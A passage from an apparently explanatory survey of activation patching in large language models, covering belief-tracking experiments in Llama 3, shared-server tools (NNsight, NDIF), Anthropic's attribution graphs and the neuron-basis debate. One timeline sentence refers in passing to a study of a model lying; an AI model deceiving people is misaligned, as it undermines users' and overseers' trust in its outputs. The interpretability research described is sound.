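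The team proposed that the model gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID marking it as first or second. The model uses these IDs to work out which drink the question is about, then looks back to that drink's position to retrieve the word. The IDs resemble the "Nth item" representation that the Chinchilla team had looked for in the correct letter heads.

An experiment on the last token tests whether the patch transfers the answer's position or the word itself. In the original story, beer comes first, coffee comes second, and the right answer is "coffee". In the other story, the right answer is "tea", which comes first. If the patch transfers the word, the model should answer "tea". If it transfers the position, the model should look up the first drink in the original story and answer "beer", which is wrong for both prompts.

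In Llama 3 70B, patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", while patches after layer 56 produced "tea", so the lookup seems to happen between layers 52 and 56. This is stronger evidence than a patch that restores a known answer, because the proposed mechanism predicted an answer that copying alone would not produce.

Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories. In the 70-billion-parameter model, Prakash and colleagues also trained masks to find subspaces of the residual stream, then replaced only those directions in the vector. These patches supported the same account. They did not run the subspace experiments on the 405-billion-parameter model because of the compute required, but patching the full vector gave similar results there.

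The experiments show where the model holds the information better than they show which components move it. The team compared heads' weights with the subspaces but did not patch individual heads. Tests on an existing set of more varied stories gave preliminary support for the mechanism in Llama 3 70B. However, the information occupied different subspaces, so those found on one kind of story cannot simply be reused on another.

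### What these studies patched

The table gives the size of each search for one pair of prompts. The counts follow from the number of layers, heads and tokens.

| Study | Model | Unit patched | Patches in a full sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell and colleagues | LLaMA-2-70b-chat | Blocks of five attention layers, then heads | 76 blocks, then 320 heads |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Heads and MLPs at each token, then neurons | 20,800 before the neurons |
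| Yang and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Heads | 5,120 in each of three searches |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Whole residual stream, then subspaces | 80 per experiment |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3.1 405B | Whole residual stream | 126 per experiment |
| Sen Sharma and colleagues | Llama 70B | Queries of heads | 5,120, then a trained mask |

None of the five studies describes using attribution patching. Most of their searches were coarse enough to run actual patches rather than approximate them, and the prompts were short. An arithmetic prompt has four tokens, so 20,800 patches process about as many tokens as 81 runs of a 1,024-token prompt. The exception is the neuron search by Nikankin and colleagues, who examined MLPs containing about 1.2 million neurons in Llama 3 70B.

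Both teams that trained masks had access to gradients at this size and used them to search for sets of heads or directions that work together. Attribution patching instead estimates the effect of each patch separately. Training a mask may be more useful when other heads hide one head's effect, but the mask must be retrained for each task.

### Open weights and shared servers

Lieberum and colleagues could study Chinchilla because they worked at the company that built it. Patching requires access to a model's internal values, which commercial interfaces do not normally provide, so outside researchers need the weights.

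Patching also requires enough memory to run the model. At 16 bits per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte graphics processors. Yang and colleagues used two such processors, as did Prakash and colleagues for their 70-billion-parameter model. Nikankin and colleagues used four. A 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes at the same precision and would need at least 11.

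Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way to share such a model. NNsight is a software library for reading and changing a network's internal values. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large models loaded on its servers. An experiment runs as follows:

1. The researcher writes the patch in ordinary Python code on a local computer.
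2. NNsight turns the code into a graph of operations and sends it to NDIF.
3. The server runs the model and carries out the patch at the specified place.
4. It returns only the values that the researcher asked to save, such as a logit difference.

Several researchers can use one copy of the model because their patches do not permanently change it. Running the patch on the server also avoids sending large activations over the internet. An earlier shared system, Petals, had to send them to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, patching through NDIF was faster than loading and running the model on a dedicated machine for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

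Prakash and colleagues ran their 405-billion-parameter experiments on NDIF's shared servers, at 8 bits per parameter. The other work in the table could run on a few processors, so open weights mattered more than shared servers for models of 70 billion parameters.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied only models that scored below 40% on MMLU, the benchmark on which Chinchilla scored 68%. Much better open models were available by then, so access has not been the only obstacle. NDIF cannot provide access to closed models unless their owners agree to take part.

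### Attribution graphs at Anthropic

Anthropic, which could study its own closed models, used a different method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which show how features of a prompt combine to produce the next token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not published that model's size, so it is unclear whether it has at least 70 billion parameters.

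The method replaces the model's MLPs with a trained network called a cross-layer transcoder. Its units, or features, are meant to represent recognisable concepts, and only a few are active at once. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

For a particular prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values in the real model. They also add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLPs' output. The replacement model then gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a sum of separate contributions:

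contribution of feature s to feature t = activation of s × connection from s to t

If feature s has an activation of 2 and the connection weight is 0.5, s contributes 1, and doubling its activation would double its contribution. The effects between features are linear because the remaining nonlinearity is inside the features, and everything else that could change the connection is fixed. Unlike the estimates from attribution patching, these direct effects are exact within the replacement model, but that model may work differently from the original.

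The researchers therefore still need patches. They suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed an intermediate step through features for Texas. When the researchers replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

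Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only part of the mechanism. A particular limitation is that the graphs hold attention weights fixed, which avoids the problem of saturated attention but leaves unexplained why a head attends where it does. The query patches in Llama 70B address this question.

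### Are neurons good enough?

Transcoders take a lot of work to train and leave some of each MLP's output unexplained. Researchers use them because they believe each neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which makes it a poor unit of analysis. In 2026, researchers at two companies challenged that view.

Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Under that count, a neuron could represent one concept when positive and another when negative. Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

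This matters for patching because neurons are already part of the model, so an experimenter can replace a neuron's value without training another network or accounting for reconstruction error. The arithmetic study partly fits this view. It matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to simple numerical patterns, but it tested those neurons only on arithmetic, so they might do other things in ordinary text.

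Patching neurons one at a time would also make compute a problem again, because Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million of them at each token. If neurons are the right units, gradient estimates of patching effects will be more useful at this size than they have been so far.

### How long each step took

The main methods appeared at fairly regular intervals, but not on steadily newer or larger models:

| Work | Date | Months since the previous row | Main or largest model tested | Model's release |
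|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | February 2022 | – | GPT-2 XL | November 2019 |
| Path patching | November 2022 | 9 | GPT-2 small | February 2019 |
| Chinchilla study | July 2023 | 8 | Chinchilla 70B | March 2022 |
| AtP\* | March 2024 | 8 | Pythia-12B | 2023 |
| Belief tracking | May 2025 | 14 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 |

The circuit study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, appeared 17 months after causal tracing on GPT-2 XL. By then Chinchilla was 16 months old and OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, so the 17 months don't measure how long interpretability took to reach frontier models. The lying study came out only four months after LLaMA 2, but LLaMA 2 was not a frontier model either.

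Patching has continued on larger open models. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) patched Qwen3-235B, a 2025 model that has 235 billion parameters and uses about 22 billion of them for each token. The experiment used a probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations. When solutions that the probe normally classified as valid had their activations replaced at every layer with those from an invalid answer, the probe classified them as invalid.

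This is a much weaker test than the searches in Llama. Replacing every layer is close to replacing the text itself, and the result shows a change in the probe's verdict rather than in the model's answer. The same study patched one layer at a time only in GPT-oss-20B, where this often changed the model's own verdict. None of the patching studies described here used a model released in 2026.
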